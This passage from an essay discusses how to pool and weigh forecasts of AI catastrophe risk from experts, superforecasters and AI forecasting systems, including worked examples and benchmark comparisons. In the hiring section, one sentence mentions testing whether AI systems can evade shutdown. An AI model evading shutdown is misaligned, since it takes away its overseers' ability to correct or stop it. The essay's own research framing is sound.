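A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but suppose 60% of a group say yes. They expect 90% of people to agree with them, because they know of no other candidate. The 40% who say no expect 65% of people to wrongly say yes. On average, the group predicts that 80% will say yes and 20% will say no. Since 40% actually say no, more than the predicted 20%, the correct answer is the surprisingly popular one.

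Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the method has improved accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. It works when the people who know the truth also know why others get it wrong. Both sides of the AI debate think they are in this position. Some people who worry about AI risk think others are misled by how slowly the world usually changes, and some sceptics think others are misled by science fiction.

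The "surprisingly popular" rule favors views that are more common than people expect, but a view can be more common than expected for reasons unrelated to its truth. If newspapers mostly quote alarmed researchers, people will overestimate how many researchers are alarmed. The rule will then favor the calm view, even if the alarm is justified. The rule also depends on some members of the group knowing the answer, and nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

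### Weighting each part of the question

Another possibility is to pool opinions separately on each part of the question, such as how capable AI will become and how governments will respond, giving most weight on each part to the group with the best evidence. Todd found that AI experts have been more accurate than superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. They have no such advantage in politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a scenario Kokotajlo wrote before *AI 2027*. The earlier scenario's technical forecasts held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

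The next table shows how this could work, using invented figures in the first row. The second row gives the two groups' actual median answers after the 2022 tournament, when the organisers asked them to assume that AI had become about this capable.

| Part | AI experts | Superforecasters | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace all human labour by 2070 | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
| If so, AI causes extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% | 2.5% |
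| Both | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The pooled figure in the first row is an average that gives the experts three times as much weight as the other group, because they have a better record on AI progress. The pooled figure in the second row is the geometric mean of the two groups' odds, weighted equally because neither group has a record on extinction. If the first row also used equal weights, the final answer would be 1.6% instead of 1.8%.

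The extra weight makes so little difference because we only have evidence about the groups' accuracy on AI progress, where their estimates differ by a factor of just 1.6. The factor is six for their estimates of what would happen next. The real gap on AI progress may be smaller than 1.6, since the two groups in the 2023 project almost agreed about it.

Multiplying pooled figures can also give the wrong answer. Imagine that a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong. Half of a panel think AI companies are reckless and give each failure an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The other half think the companies are careful and give each a 20% chance. The average for every step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁴, or 6%. But if one half of the panel is right and we don't know which, the risk is

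(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) / 2 = 0.21

or 21%. Multiplying the averages ignores the fact that the same recklessness would make all four failures more likely. Unless the parts are unrelated, it is safer for each person to multiply their own figures and for the analyst to pool the results.

### When to defer

All these methods assume that someone has already decided who belongs on the panel. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't judge their technical claims herself. She can consider how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how accurate they have been.

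Goldman thought past accuracy might be the best evidence a novice has for choosing between experts. She may not be able to follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether an eclipse happens on the day he predicted. Arguments can also help her indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps repeating his original claim, that is some evidence in favour of the first, although a quick and confident speaker may just be good at debating.

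The number of people who hold a view is weaker evidence than it seems. If hundreds of students would repeat their professor's conclusion whether or not it was true, their agreement adds no evidence for it. If a more critical student would accept 95% of her true conclusions but only 60% of her false ones, his agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. So before counting how many AI researchers hold a view, it helps to know how often they reject their colleagues' views.

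In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) similarly recommends asking who benefits if people believe a technology executive's prediction of disaster, and what data supports it. She expects the answers to weaken most such predictions, and points out that people have a terrible record of predicting disruptive technology. These questions are sensible, but they apply equally to an executive who says his products are safe, and the poor record of prediction is also a reason to doubt reassurance.

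Once a novice has a weighted estimate from a panel of people she trusts, she has to decide whether to believe it over her own. The case for believing it is that she is one more member of the crowd. If she and 20 other people make errors of about the same size, and everyone's errors are independent, the most accurate estimate gives her view a weight of 1/21. Most people have no reason to think they are much better judges of AI risk than everyone on a well-chosen panel.

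One argument against deference is that it can destroy the information it relies on. Imagine 11 people who each have a piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If they all report what their own evidence suggests, the majority is right 92% of the time. If they speak in turn and each considers what the others have said, they start to ignore their own evidence as soon as one answer is two votes ahead. The group is then right only about 84% of the time.

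A novice may also have found a specific mistake, such as the misleading base rate in the forecasts about famous mathematics problems. Unlike a general feeling that the panel is wrong, a flaw like this is a good reason to depart from its estimate, if she has checked whether the panel's members already have an answer.

### What to believe, what to publish and whom to fund

A researcher can believe the weighted estimate without publishing it as her own. If she adopts a panel's 2% and then gives that figure in a survey, the survey will count the panel's opinion twice. She would help readers more by publishing the estimate she reached from her own evidence, along with her reasoning, and separately giving the estimate she would act on after considering other people's views.

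Research also depends on people working on ideas that most of their colleagues doubt. A researcher who gives her own theory a 20% chance of being right can reasonably spend three years on it, as long as she doesn't tell a minister it is probably true.

An applicant's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction is little guide to how good they will be at the job. A team that tests whether AI systems can evade shutdown could give applicants a flawed test and see who finds the flaw. If the team hires only people who share its view of the risk, its members are also more likely to all miss the same thing.

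Funders should consider what their money would achieve as well as which view is most likely. Suppose a charity gives the worried view a 20% chance of being right. A project worth ten units if that view is right and nothing otherwise has an expected value of two units, so it is a better choice than a project worth 1.5 units in either case. Because the first grants in an area usually achieve the most, it can also make sense to fund people who disagree with each other.

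### AI systems as forecasters

A panel can now include AI systems as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Some of its questions are about data such as share prices, and others come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction websites.

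Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes a scale on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A person would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't, which is a Brier score of 0.19. That is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

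The comparison isn't quite fair, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but says that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, raised more objections before the July result in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It argued that many of the questions favour systems with quick access to data, and that with so many systems tested, one may do well by luck. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results on the data questions.

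The forecasting site Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The choice of AI systems mattered a great deal, because a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

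Speed is one of the main advantages of AI forecasting systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He adds that AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

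The 12.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 cited earlier from four leading AI models comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026 and updates regularly. The same models' median estimates were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with 0.3% and 2% for the institute's human experts. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

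The four models shouldn't count as four separate voices. They have learned from much of the same text, which probably includes many human estimates of AI risk, so they may partly repeat people who are already on the panel. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula for people who share sources gives

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 1.2

independent opinions. Treating the models as one voice still makes a difference. For a catastrophe by 2100, the geometric mean of odds of the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 2.13% is 3.3%. Adding the models' 12.3% with equal weight raises it to 5.2%.

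Whether the models deserve equal weight is uncertain, because their skill may not extend to the questions that matter most for AI risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, discusses three kinds of question on which their skill is unproven, including conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts told Alexander that the systems still trail the best superforecasters. The Outlook relies on conditional forecasts to estimate how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Under that condition, the models' estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.4, but nobody knows how accurate that adjustment is.

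Causal questions are harder still. A model might correctly predict that catastrophe is more likely in worlds where governments pass strict AI laws, because frightening accidents would lead to such laws. That would not mean the laws cause the danger. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where, unlike in the real world, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

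The remaining doubt about AI forecasters is that they, like human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Clay Institute's problems that year, shortly before it solved one. Some experts see these underestimates as a run of related surprises rather than a special weakness in forecasting AI progress, but anyone who uses the models' risk estimates should check what rate of progress they assume.

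Harford worries mainly that people who ask a machine for a probability will miss the benefit of working it out themselves. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised. A committee on AI risk could get some of this benefit if its members wrote down their own probabilities and reasons before looking at the models' answers. This would also make their opinions independent enough to be worth pooling.
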